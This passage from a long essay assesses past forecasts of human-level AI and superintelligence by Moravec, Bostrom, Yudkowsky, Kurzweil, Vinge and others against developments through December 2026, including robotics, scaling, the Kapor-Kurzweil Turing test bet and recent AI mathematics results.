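Turning a map into a working brain has been harder, and long efforts to simulate a 302-neuron worm have failed. In 2024, however, researchers connected very simple model neurons according to the fly map, and the simulation correctly predicted which neurons set off feeding and grooming. This is modest evidence for Bostrom's 1998 view that simplified neurons would be good enough, though a few reflexes are a small part of what a fly does.

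The Blue Brain researchers took the opposite approach and simulated each neuron in great detail. According to Bostrom, they aimed in 2005 to finish their model of a cortical column within two to three years. The project announced a first model at the end of 2007, so in a narrow sense it was on time. It didn't publish its full reconstruction, which covered about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses of rat cortex, until 2015. The reconstruction reproduced several patterns of activity that biologists had recorded in real tissue, but it couldn't do anything a person would call intelligent.

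Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain project, said in 2009 that a model of the human brain was possible within ten years. The project closed at the end of 2024 without one. In November 2025, researchers from the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions used the Fugaku supercomputer to simulate a whole mouse cortex, with about nine million detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses. A human brain has nearly 10,000 times as many neurons. Emulation may still succeed, but developers did not use it to build the AI of 2026.

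### Robots that retrace evolution

Moravec expected robots to repeat the mental evolution of vertebrates about ten million times faster than it happened in nature. He found the comparison reassuring because evolution had proved that a path of small, individually useful steps exists. In his 1998 exchange with Hanson, he estimated that evolution had needed at most 10¹⁸ survival trials, including failures, and he thought engineers had already repeated much of that work.

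In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec described four generations of general-purpose robots. The first would carry out programs for simple chores as inflexibly as a lizard. The second would learn from rewards and punishments, such as a good mark for finishing quickly and a bad one for breaking something. The third would rehearse tasks in a simulated world before attempting them. The fourth would add abstract reasoning, using descendants of the theorem provers and expert systems of the time. In *Robots, After All*, Moravec (2003) kept the same sequence but raised the computing requirements and moved the dates.

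| Generation | MIPS, 1999 version | Date, 1999 version | MIPS, 2003 version | Date, 2003 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 5,000 | 2010 | 10,000 | 2020 |
| Mouse | 100,000 | None given | 300,000 | About 2033 |
| Monkey | 5 million | None given | 10 million | About 2043 |
| Human | 100 million | 2040 | 300 million | About 2053 |

In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) had earlier expected a thousandfold increase in computing power over the next decade to make reptile-like robots possible, which would have been around 2001. Over twelve years of forecasting, the predicted date became nearly twenty years later.

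Moravec (2000) was more accurate about single-purpose machines. In *Robots*, he expected small automatic vacuum cleaners in homes around 2005, and iRobot started selling the Roomba in 2002. For 2010, he predicted a vacuum cleaner that would map the home, plan its own routes, recharge itself and empty its own dust bag. The Roomba i7+ did all of that in 2018, eight years later than he predicted.

No robot that could do almost any simple household chore was on sale in 2010 or 2020. The $20,000 home humanoid that 1X began taking orders for in October 2025 still falls short of Moravec's first generation of robots, since the company planned to have human operators steer it remotely through chores it hadn't learned.

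A lack of computing power doesn't explain the delay. Since 2025 a single graphics card has matched his estimate of 100 million MIPS for a human brain, and a robot can use one by radio link, as his own test robot did with a desktop computer. In *Rise of the Robots* he wrote that if his assumption was wrong, people would find skills that robots still lacked after they had enough computing power to match the whole brain. By his numbers, robots reached that point with less general competence than his lizard. This is strong evidence against his claim that computing power sets the pace in robotics, though it doesn't prove that a principle is missing, because software may yet catch up.

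His view of neural networks has also held up poorly. In a 1998 reply to Sandberg, he wrote that learning methods more specialized than neural nets seemed "much superior for robots". He argued that brains have to use shallow masses of slow components, while robots have fast serial processors. The argument was sensible until chip makers turned to parallel processors, which suit neural networks very well. Neural networks now control many of the most capable robots.

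He did describe much of how those networks learn. Engineers now train robots to wall by letting them practise in thousands of parallel simulations and rewarding what works, which combines his second and third generations. But he wrongly expected engineers to add abstract reasoning last, to robots that already moved well. Since about 2023, Google and others have instead taken models that can already discuss a task in words and trained them to move a robot arm.

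### Designing a mind from parts

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) argued that past AI projects had failed because researchers kept looking for one simple principle, a habit he called "physics envy". He thought intelligence consists of many specialized parts that depend on each other, so losing one can disable the whole, as losing the heart does to a body. His design therefore had five levels, each built from the one below: code, systems for handling the senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation.

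He included neural networks among the approaches that relied too much on one idea, calling them "generically intelligent" but not generally intelligent. He granted that they could learn to solve any problem whose solution they could approach through small enough improvements, given the available computing power. Far more problems met that condition than he supposed. He also argued that leaving out the senses had been a mistake, yet GPT-3, which learned only from text, could write about nearly any subject.

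One of his predictions held up well. He expected AI to start as a primitive general intelligence and grow more complex, rather than start with narrow skills and become general later. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, could attempt almost any kind of writing but did most of it badly, and its successors improved at nearly everything together. But they improved through more training on much the same task, and nobody designed the five levels.

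Yudkowsky expected quick results from a small group. According to *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, he thought in 2001 that his team's AI would pass human level by 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, and in 2005 he planned to use a deeper successor to the 2002 theory, which might need only a few brilliant programmers. In a 2008 debate with Hanson, he still pictured a small team in a basement with some new insights. Hanson gave more weight to computing power and to content, the knowledge a system contains. Hanson's view fits what happened much better, though he wasn't imagining deep learning either.

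In July 2001, the Singularity Institute also began work on Flare, a programming language that would let an AI examine and change its own source code, according to KurzweilAI's *XML-based 'Flare' programming language project launched* (2001). Flare was to store both programs and data as XML, a format of labelled, nested elements, so that a program could attach notes to its own code without breaking it. An AI would read the notes on a function, change the function, check that it still obeyed its declared rules and compare its score on an attached test.

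The Singularity Institute's *Goals of Flare* (2001) said the Flare programming language would solve problems that no other language could realistically handle. But it also said that at least nine-tenths of self-improving AI was cognitive science and had little to do with the language. The institute cancelled the project in 2003, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

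The cycle of changing, testing and keeping the best version has since become useful. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, a language model proposes changes to a program, and the system runs each version and keeps the ones that score best. AlphaEvolve works on ordinary programming languages because the model learned them from examples.

### Webmind and its successors

Ben Goertzel, a former mathematics and psychology professor, also thought a mind would be made of many interacting parts, but he expected them to organize themselves. In his theory, a mind consists of many small software agents that recognize patterns in one another and create new agents. He and five co-founders started a company, later called Webmind, to build such a mind. *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (Goertzel, 2001) describes the goal as a program that could read everything online, understand much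 of it and publish new information.

Webmind Inc. planned to finish its human-level "AI Engine" in mid-2002 and to support itself until then with simpler products, such as a program that predicted financial markets from the news. When asked whether the software would work, one early investor said that it depended on what "work" meant. In April 2001 the firm announced that it was almost certainly bankrupt because a large investor had pulled out at the last moment.

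Goertzel blamed funding but also admitted that the work was taking longer than he had projected. He had never managed a large software project, and he had tried for years without success to turn his theory into rigorous mathematics. In June 2001 he was seeking investors for a new company, Cognitive Bioscience. Its *Business Plan Executive Summary* (2001) proposed that about a dozen former Webmind staff would write software for analysing gene activity.

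Goertzel continued the AI work at another company, Novamente. In 2008 Novamente donated its code to OpenCog, an open-source project that the Singularity Institute helped to fund, and he directed the institute's part of the project until 2010. Work on his designs continued for many years after Webmind closed and still hasn't produced human-level AI, so Webmind probably wouldn't have produced it even if an investor had stayed in 2001.

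### Evolving the circuits

Hugo de Garis, a researcher at the ATR laboratory in Japan, wanted to skip the design stage. He used Xilinx chips whose circuits can be rearranged by loading a new string of bits. His method treated that string like a genome. It generated many random versions, tested the neural circuit each one produced, kept the best and varied them again. In the mid-1990s he aimed to build an artificial brain of a billion neurons by 2001, and he later planned one of about 75 million to control a robot kitten. ATR ended the work, his next employer went bankrupt in 2001, and the robot never received its artificial brain.

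Bostrom mentioned de Garis's chips as a way of tolerating faulty hardware, and in the commentary with Hanson, a systems architect named Dan Clemmensen suggested using similar chips as fast, reprogrammable helpers for an ordinary processor. Neither idea led to a leading AI system. Evolution is poorly suited to training large networks because each trial gives only one score for the whole circuit. Backpropagation calculates a separate correction for every weight from the same trial, so it needs far fewer trials to train a network with billions of weights.

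### What worked

The recipe behind current language models has four main steps.

1. Developers give a transformer random weights and show it a stretch of text. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token.
2. They measure the error as −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If p was 0.5, the error is about 0.7, and if p was 0.01, it is about 4.6. Backpropagation then adjusts each weight to make the error smaller. They repeat this over trillions of tokens.
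3. The result can continue any text but doesn't reliably answer questions. So they train it further on examples of good answers, and then on people's judgements about which of two answers is better.
4. They give it problems with answers that a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model makes many attempts, writing out its reasoning, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. OpenAI's o1 made this method prominent in 2024.

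The last two steps are forms of reinforcement learning, or learning from reward, which Bostrom and Moravec both mentioned. Neither suggested next-word prediction. Goertzel came closest to predicting where the knowledge would come from, since he wanted his program to read the whole internet, but he expected to engineer the mind first and have it read afterwards.

Moravec came closest to predicting the shift from hand-coding to learning, and he had data to support it. In 1998 he described how programs that read printed text had used hand-made detectors for parts of letters when computers ran at about 10 MIPS. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, programs appeared that learned typefaces from examples, and the newest ones learned everything that way. Speech recognition had changed in the same way, and one system at his university learned from hundreds of hours of recordings by volunteers. He expected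 learning to matter more as computers improved, and no one in the group made a better short forecast of the next 25 years.

Hanson objected to the argument, pointing out that many AI researchers had avoided speech, handwriting and chess because these fields needed so much computing. They had instead chosen problems limited by a lack of knowledge, and there was no particular reason for progress on those to follow the speed of computers. Moravec answered that intelligence needed "Teraops as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". When Hanson asked whether faster computers would help to acquire the terabytes, Moravec replied only that computing power was the main limit for now.

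They did turn out to help with language, because a big enough network can extract knowledge from text people have already written. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or roughly 60 terabytes, and one copy needs about 4 trillion operations per second. Moravec's phrase was therefore close on both data and computing speed. Hanson's distinction still holds in robotics.

Another commenter, the Polish researcher Włodzisław Duch, doubted that speed would solve AI's classic problems. He wrote that a researcher could simulate a few neurons well or many neurons crudely, but that the crude ones couldn't do the same job. Language models use very large numbers of extremely crude neurons, and although they don't do everything a brain does, they do far more than he expected.

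Moravec and Bostrom both foresaw the copying of trained weights. Moravec noted that every customer's copy of a speech program was "born" fully educated. Bostrom concluded more broadly that the achievements of artificial minds could add up in a way that humans' can't, since a new AI could load a pioneering AI's "synaptic weight-matrix" and immediately match its abilities. Anyone with enough computer memory can now do this with Llama 3.1 or DeepSeek-V3, whose weights are free to download. Bostrom was unsure whether people could also combine the best parts of several AIs. They can to some extent, by averaging the weights of closely related models.

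### Why scaling came as a surprise

In a conversation recorded in 2009, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson told Yudkowsky that superhuman AI might be thousands of years away. In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson admits that this was a mistake but adds that Yudkowsky was wrong about the mechanism. As Aaronson remembers it, Yudkowsky expected someone to discover a revolutionary "key" to AI. Instead, neural networks kept improving as developers made them larger, "in a way that neither of us expected".

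The word "key" is a little unfair, because the 2002 paper is largely an attack on people who look for one. But Yudkowsky did expect the breakthrough to come from a better theory of minds, and Aaronson is right that it came mostly from scale. In 2014 Aaronson wondered why nobody was training a chatbot on all the text on the internet, and assumed the experts had a good reason not to.

Misha Belkin, who works on the theory of machine learning, commented under the post that the theory of the time seemed to rule out such progress with any method in the foreseeable future. Large networks often generalize well, but a standard worry was that a network with more weights than training examples would memorize them and learn nothing general. Belkin thinks his field overestimated both its own understanding and the complexity of human intelligence.

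Aaronson says that even with hindsight he knows of no principle that would have let him predict the boom. That seems too generous to the people who missed it. In Moravec's examples from the 1990s, learning programs overtook hand-made ones as computers got faster, and anybody could have extended the pattern to language. But they couldn't have used it to work out how large a network had to be before it could hold a conversation, and researchers still can't predict very well which abilities will appear at which size.

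### Moravec's landscape

Moravec also forecast the order in which machines would acquire human abilities. He pictured computers as a flood rising over a "landscape of human competence", with arithmetic and rote memorization in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. The flood had covered the lowlands fifty years earlier, had reached the foothills by the time he wrote, and would cover the peaks in another fifty years, by about 2048. He reasoned that humans are extremely good at moving and perceiving because animals have done both for hundreds of millions of years, while calculation and proof are recent and awkward for the brain.

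He placed theorem proving at the water's edge because in 1996 a program called EQP had proved an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. EQP ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer. But it searched through the consequences of a few short equations, and most research mathematics doesn't take that form. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind didn't reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, until July 2025.

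Progress was very fast after that. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus (OpenAI, 2026, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*). In November, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about prime numbers. Three years earlier, the physicist Mark Srednicki had commented under Aaronson's post that human-level AI did not seem close. His test was whether a machine could find a known proof of a much easier theorem about primes, and he noted that ChatGPT couldn't yet multiply.

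Machines could hold a good conversation several years before they could do original mathematics, which is the reverse of Moravec's order. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen had judges chat by text for five minutes with a person and a machine. When told to play a particular character, GPT-4.5 convinced the judges that it was the human 73% of the time. Social interaction also involves faces, voices and long relationships, so machines haven't mastered all of it.

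His order has held up for physical skills. Machines that can prove theorems no human could prove still make mistakes when handling objects. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reported that a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested general-purpose language models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid, and the best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

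Moravec knew from experience how much reliability matters. In *Rise of the Robots* he wrote that factory customers wanted at least six months without trouble and rejected robots that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner. A robot that picks one part a minute with 96% success fails about every 25 minutes. Driving shows that the last few percent can take decades. In 1995 a car from Moravec's institute steered itself for more than 95% of a trip across the United States, but Waymo did not offer the general public rides with nobody at the wheel until 2020.

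How long ago a skill evolved is therefore only part of the explanation. Conversation is much older than mathematics, but networks can learn it from a vast written record. Mathematics has a smaller record, but a computer can check many of the answers, which makes reinforcement learning easier. Robotics has less of both advantages. Almost nobody records the forces in a hand as it folds a shirt, and a robot's failed attempt takes time and can break something. Robotics companies now pay people to operate robots by remote control so networks can learn from the recordings.

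## The dates given for human-level AI and superintelligence

The forecasters named dates after estimating the hardware, budget and software. The earliest dates have passed without human-level AI, and several others fall between 2028 and 2033. The dates are hard to compare because they often refer to different events, from the arrival of a fast enough computer to the arrival of a machine more intelligent than anyone alive.

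AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* collects 21 dated arguments and adds three people to the main group: Eder, who argued for 2035 in an online post; Peter Voss, an AI entrepreneur; and Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010. Legg published his forecast in 2009, which is slightly too late to score, but it is useful to compare with Kurzweil's.

| Author | Written | Event | Date or range | Stated confidence | Status, December 2026 |
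|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | Within 30 years | "I believe" | Failed in 2023 |
| Vinge | 1993 | The same | 2005 to 2030 | "Surprised" if outside it | Open |
| Eder | 1993 | Singularity | 2035 | None | Open |
| Yudkowsky | 1996 | Singularity | 2021 | None | Failed |
| Bostrom | 1998 | Superintelligence | First third of the century | Only a "case for" it | Open |
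| Moravec | 1998 | $1,000 computer matching the brain | Before 2030 | None | True by 32-bit speed |
| Moravec | 1999 | Human-level robots | 2040 | None | Open |
| Webmind (Goertzel) | By 2001 | Human-level "AI Engine" | Mid-2002 | A company plan | Failed |
| Yudkowsky | 2001 | AI that surpasses humans | 2005 to 2020 | "Probably" 2008 or 2010 | Failed |
| Yudkowsky | 2002 | Singularity | 2005 to 2020 | "More likely" 2008 to 2015 | Failed |
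| Kurzweil | 2002 | Computer passes the Turing test | By the end of 2029 | A $20,000 bet | Open |
| Moravec | 2003 | Human-level robots | About 2053 | None | Open |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Human-level AI | 2029 | None | Open |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Singularity | 2045 | None | Open |
| Voss | 2007 | Human-level AI | Within 10 years | Probably within 5 | Failed |
| Bostrom | 2008 | Superintelligence | By 2033 | Less than 50% | Open |
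| Legg | 2009 | Human-level AI | 2028 | Average of possible dates | Open |

### What each author meant

Vinge's essay gives two deadlines for greater-than-human intelligence. The first was within thirty years, a period that ended in March 2023. He added the second, a fixed range of 2005 to 2030, because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been making claims like this for thirty years. Vinge didn't explain why the range ends seven years after the first deadline.

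He also thought the event could happen in four ways. Computers could become superhumanly intelligent, large networks could "wake up" along with their users, people could merge closely with their machines, or biologists could improve the human brain. He thought linking people with computers was probably much easier than building pure AI.

That makes his forecast easier to satisfy, though still not trivial. He believed in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test, and he didn't count that as the singularity. So a scientist working with a 2026 chatbot doesn't clearly qualify either. *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010) kept the same range of dates but described the event more strictly, as the arrival of creatures that "surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension".

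Yudkowsky's 1996 date came from a short calculation, which Papworth quotes in a 2005 blog post. It assumes that computing speed doubles every two years, and that once AIs do the research, it doubles every two years of their subjective time. The first doubling after AIs match humans takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These intervals add up to four years, at which point speed would in theory be infinite. Yudkowsky got 2021 for that point, which puts human-equivalent AI in about 2017. He calculated the starting point from computing speeds and the brain's raw power, so he was assuming that the software would be ready when the hardware was.

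Some of his other dates were goals. *The Plan to Singularity*, which he wrote before founding the Singularity Institute, set a target of 2010 and explained why 2005 would be better. His range of 2005 to 2020, however, was a forecast. He later said that his best guess had been 2008 to 2015, and that he had widened it until an earlier or later date seemed unlikely.

The writer Kevin Kelly mistakenly listed Bostrom as expecting the singularity in 2004, which was only Bostrom's earliest date for sufficiently fast hardware.

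The evidence on Goertzel's predictions is weaker. Webmind's mid-2002 completion date was part of a business plan, and companies have reasons to make those optimistic. In a 2006 talk, he said a "positive singularity" was ten years away if people really tried. It hadn't happened by 2016, but he could fairly answer that few people tried.

Kurzweil expected a machine to match human intelligence by 2029, and machine intelligence on an enormous scale by 2045. According to Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity*, he thought $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ operations per second by the mid-2040s. At 10¹⁶ operations per second per brain, that is the computing power of ten billion human brains. A trillion dollars a year would buy a billion such machines, so each year's new computers would have a billion times the computing power of all human brains combined.

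Kurzweil and Vinge disagreed much less about timing than an archived Wikipedia article, *Technological singularity*, suggests. The article contrasts Kurzweil's date of 2045 with Vinge's prediction of before 2030, but the event Vinge predicted is closer to what Kurzweil expected around 2029.

The computing power Kurzweil forecast for 2045 now looks out of reach. To get there, graphics cards would have to double in speed for the same price almost 40 more times from the RTX 5090, which would take 80 to 100 years at the pace Epoch AI measured. Unless AI greatly speeds up chip-making, his computing figure would be wrong even if superintelligence arrived well before 2045.

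### Did Moravec predict human-level AI for 2010?

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky wrote an imaginary speech in which the Moravec of 1988 concludes that strong AI should first arrive around 2010. The fictional Moravec adds that two errors in the same direction would shift the date by only about seven years. Other readers of *Mind Children* objected that Moravec had predicted only the hardware for 2010.

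The disputed sentence does concern hardware. In it, Moravec predicted that the 10¹³ operations per second he thought a "humanlike computer" needed would be available for $10 million before 2010 and for $1,000 by 2030. He also put human equivalence 40 years away, in about 2028, though readers disagree about whether he meant computing power here too. The clearest passage about abilities describes robots working beside people in half a century, or about 2038. He expected them to reason far better than humans, and to move and perceive about as well.

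Moravec's opinion of AI funding also counts against the 2010 reading. He thought progress depended on the computers that ordinary researchers had, and in his 2004 account he recalled that by the mid-1980s "even an AI supercomputer seemed unlikely". If he doubted that AI researchers would ever get a supercomputer, he was not predicting AI for the year when supercomputers became fast enough. His recollection is weak evidence on its own because it came 16 years after the book, but it agrees with what the book says.

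So Yudkowsky probably misread Moravec, and the book's date for human-level machines is between 2028 and 2038. The mistake is understandable because "humanlike computer" is ambiguous and because, according to AI Impacts, Moravec had argued in 1978 that thinking machines would begin to appear as soon as the hardware was cheap, if software kept pace.

The 2010 date was at least 16 years too early if read as a prediction of human-level AI, but slightly too late if read as a prediction of the hardware. By 2004, Virginia Tech had linked 1,100 dual-processor Macintosh computers into a machine that exceeded 10¹³ operations per second, for about $6 million.

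### How the dates moved

Critics often complain that AI forecasters postpone the predicted date as it approaches. By his own account, Moravec did this at first with his dates for sufficient computing power.

| When he made the forecast | What he expected to use | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | A million linked chips, costing a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| Late 1970s | A supercomputer, with an effort like that of the weapons labs | About 2000 |
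| Mid-1980s | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

In less than 25 years, Moravec postponed his predicted date for human-level AI by 46 years, mostly because he came to assume a much smaller budget. In 1974 he imagined a project on the scale of the Apollo programme, costing about $3 billion, but by the 1990s he was waiting for a $1,000 home computer to be powerful enough. He had found that the cost of transistors fell a hundredfold every decade, and at that rate it takes 32 years to make up for a budget three million times smaller. His estimate of the brain's computing power also rose a hundredfold, which adds another ten years, so the two changes account for 42 of the 46 years.

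His predicted dates slipped mostly because he lost hope that anyone would pay for a huge project, so the slippage is weak evidence of his skill at extrapolating prices. Private companies did pay for such projects in the 2020s.

His account may also simplify what happened. He remembered that by the end of the 1970s he expected a wait of about 20 years, but in the 1978 article he expected cheap brain-equivalent hardware in ten. He may have changed his mind within a year or two, or he may have remembered the changes in his estimate as smoother than they were.

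After the mid-1980s, his date for adequate hardware barely changed. He now required ten times the computing power at a tenth of the price, but computing costs had fallen faster than he expected. Between 1999 and 2003, however, he moved his date for human-level robots from 2040 to about 2053.

Yudkowsky's dates, by contrast, moved earlier. In January 2001 Jim Fehlinger remarked on a mailing list that Yudkowsky had first said 2035, then 2025, and now 2008. Yudkowsky replied that his range still went up to 2020, but that 2025 now seemed "ridiculously far beyond" the expected date. His main reason was that he thought he had worked out how to build the AI himself on a cluster of ordinary computers, whereas he had previously imagined humanity pooling its computing power to do it.

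He had also cut his estimate of the necessary computing power by three or four orders of magnitude. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so he argued that the brain needs vast numbers of them working in parallel to do what a fast processor can do in sequence. This was reasonable for running a mind, and language models do run on less computing power than most of the early brain estimates, but he left out training. ASCI Red, the world's fastest computer in 1997, would have needed about 7,000 years to train GPT-3, which was still far from human-level.

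Yudkowsky's fourth reason was that he had stopped asking how absurd it was to think he would ever collect a pension and started asking by what date he would have to do something to get it done before the singularity. A cautious answer to the new question will be an early date, even if the evidence hasn't changed.

A year later, Yudkowsky gave 2008 to 2015 as the more likely period, so his best guess had already moved later. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* notes that he later disowned his work from before 2003, but mainly because it had ignored the difficulty of giving an AI safe goals. The essay found no public acknowledgement from Yudkowsky that his dates had been overconfident.

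Vinge and Kurzweil did not change their dates. In 2010, Vinge was still using the range 2005 to 2030, and he noted that supercomputers were keeping up with Moravec's chart. Kurzweil repeated 2029 and 2045 in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), even though his prediction for $1,000 computers had failed by a wide margin. Computing power per dollar was a major part of his original argument, so the miss should probably have made him reconsider the dates. Developers spent far more than he had assumed, which helped keep 2029 plausible.

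### People who expected it much later, or never

The AI Impacts list leaves out arguments that AI is impossible, but Vinge's essay cites some by the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle. Penrose argued that human understanding depends on processes no computer can reproduce, and Searle argued that running a program isn't enough to understand anything.

Searle makes no prediction in his argument about what machines can do, so no machine's achievement can refute it. Penrose's argument is easier to challenge with such achievements because he relied heavily on mathematical insight. Computers have now proved theorems that the best mathematicians could not, though Penrose could reply that the computers still don't understand their proofs.

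Vinge also described a workshop that the supercomputer company Thinking Machines held in 1992. Most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's power in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. A minority thought the largest machines were already within a factor of 1,000 of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons did far more computing than people generally believed, in which case hardware might be ten orders of magnitude short.

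Vinge accepted that the singularity might never happen if the last group was right. The warning sign would be hardware progress levelling off in the early 2000s because engineers could no longer cope with the complexity of chip design. Processor speeds did stall around 2004, but the cause was heat. AI developers got around the problem by using many processors at once, and nobody needed the extra ten orders of magnitude of computing power.

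Later skeptics had more specific objections. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen argued in 2011 that brain science and AI were progressing too slowly to meet Kurzweil's date of 2045. He was right about brain science, but AI developers turned out not to need faster progress there. The philosopher David Chalmers guessed in 2010 that human-level AI was more likely than not this century, but he doubted forecasts based on hardware because the algorithms looked so hard to find. Scott Aaronson allowed in 2009 that human-level AI could take thousands of years, and has since admitted he was wrong.

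Dettmers (2015), a deep-learning researcher, objected that Kurzweil's estimates of the brain's complexity and the growth in computing were out of date. Dettmers put the brain at 10²¹ operations per second or more and thought a singularity unlikely this century. The criticism of Kurzweil's hardware forecast was correct. But the prediction about the singularity also assumed that an AI must do as much computing as Dettmers attributed to the brain, and language models have made that assumption much less plausible.

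### The bet between Kapor and Kurzweil

Mitch Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil in 2002 that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029 (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*). The $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

In a Turing test, judges chat by text with hidden people and computers and try to tell them apart. Alan Turing, who proposed it in 1950, left out many details, so the bettors agreed on their own rules, published in KurzweilAI's *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002). In each trial, three judges each interview one computer and three people for two hours apiece, a total of 24 hours. Everyone may invent a life history. The people must not have enhanced their intelligence with machines, so they can't ask a chatbot for help.

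The computer has to meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
- The judges rank all four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three people.

The ranking requires the computer to seem at least as human as most of the real humans, so even a computer that nobody could distinguish from a person would fail fairly often by chance. A session includes at least three trials, but the published rules don't state how many the computer must pass.

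Kapor and Kurzweil's bet is still open. In the best-known recent experiment, by Jones and Bergen, GPT-4.5 passed for human 73% of the time, but the chats lasted five minutes. The bet calls for two-hour interviews, which give a judge time to return to earlier answers and look for inconsistencies. GPT-4.5 also needed instructions to play a particular character, and it scored only 36% without them. ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, scored 23%, so many of the judges can't have been very demanding.

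Kapor's main argument has held up poorly. He thought people learn mostly from experience, and he doubted Kurzweil's prediction that a computer could get the knowledge it needed from scanned books. Language models learned mostly from text and can discuss almost any human experience convincingly for a few minutes. Kapor could still win the bet if a two-hour interview exposes what they lack.

Forecasters lean towards Kurzweil. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 525 people gave Kurzweil's side an 85% chance in response to Barnett (2020), *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. A smaller play-money market, *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, stood at 60%. That market resolves in his favour only if the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, announces that he has won, so traders must also consider whether someone will organise the test properly.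 AI companies have little commercial reason to make an AI that hides that it is an AI.

A win for Kurzweil wouldn't show that AI had reached human level, because a machine could converse perfectly and still be unable to do many jobs. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) offered Elon Musk a bet with more varied tests and the same 2029 deadline, and supporters raised the stake to $500,000. Musk didn't respond. One test was to translate arbitrary written proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. AI has since become very good at writing computer-checkable proofs, though nobody has formally judged that test.

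### Where AI stands in December 2026

Bostrom's standard for superintelligence includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. AI comes closest to meeting it in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. It is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs the next day. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize question about the equations of fluid flow, which its AI took 88 hours to solve.

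Scientific creativity also involves deciding which questions are worth asking. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Anthropic estimated that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, but people still led most of it.

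General wisdom has no agreed test. If it includes learning a job and handling its unexpected problems, AI is well below many ordinary workers. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who expects superintelligence soon, still says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that current AIs are "worse than humans at almost everything". He says GPT-6 can solve million-dollar mathematics problems, "but it can't be my video editor". The first claim is too harsh about single tasks, since AI does many of them better than most people. It is fairer about whole jobs, where Patel thinks AI falls short partly because it learns poorly from experience.

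AI partly covers social skills. It can pass for a person in a short chat, but nobody has shown that it is much better than the most socially skilled people at negotiating, leading a group or maintaining a friendship for years.

No system is a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, which requires superiority in practically every field. None is human-level AI either, because there is still too much mental work that AI can't do as well as a person. Vinge's looser standard is harder to apply. Claude and Alpöge together did something no mathematician had managed alone, but Vinge expected the event he predicted to bring runaway progress in every field, and that hasn't happened.

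Experts disagree about how long the rest will take. In November 2026 Patel predicted that AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Earlier that year he would have said it would take at least most of a decade. Rapid progress in mathematics changed his mind, because he thinks AI research has goals that are similarly easy to check.

Patel also hosted two forecasters in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, thinks AI is more than 50% likely to surpass every human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance at 10 to 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. They differ mainly over whether AI can keep improving itself rapidly without much more hardware or data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With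 Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government within a year, if nobody slows down.

These people were the host and guests of one podcast, so they don't represent the whole field. They also predicted different events. AI could surpass experts at mental work without automating every physical job, which is part of why Erdil's 2040 is so much later than the other dates.

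### Which old dates have failed, and which look closer

Four people made the six failed forecasts in the table. Yudkowsky, Goertzel and Voss each hoped to build the AI himself with a small team, and each thought he had found a better approach than the rest of the field. Voss believed that other researchers were taking unnecessarily difficult routes and that shortcuts probably existed. The three men's dates depended on their own confidence in untested designs. Vinge based his thirty-year deadline on hardware trends, and if human-level AI arrives within the next few years, he will have missed by much less than they did.

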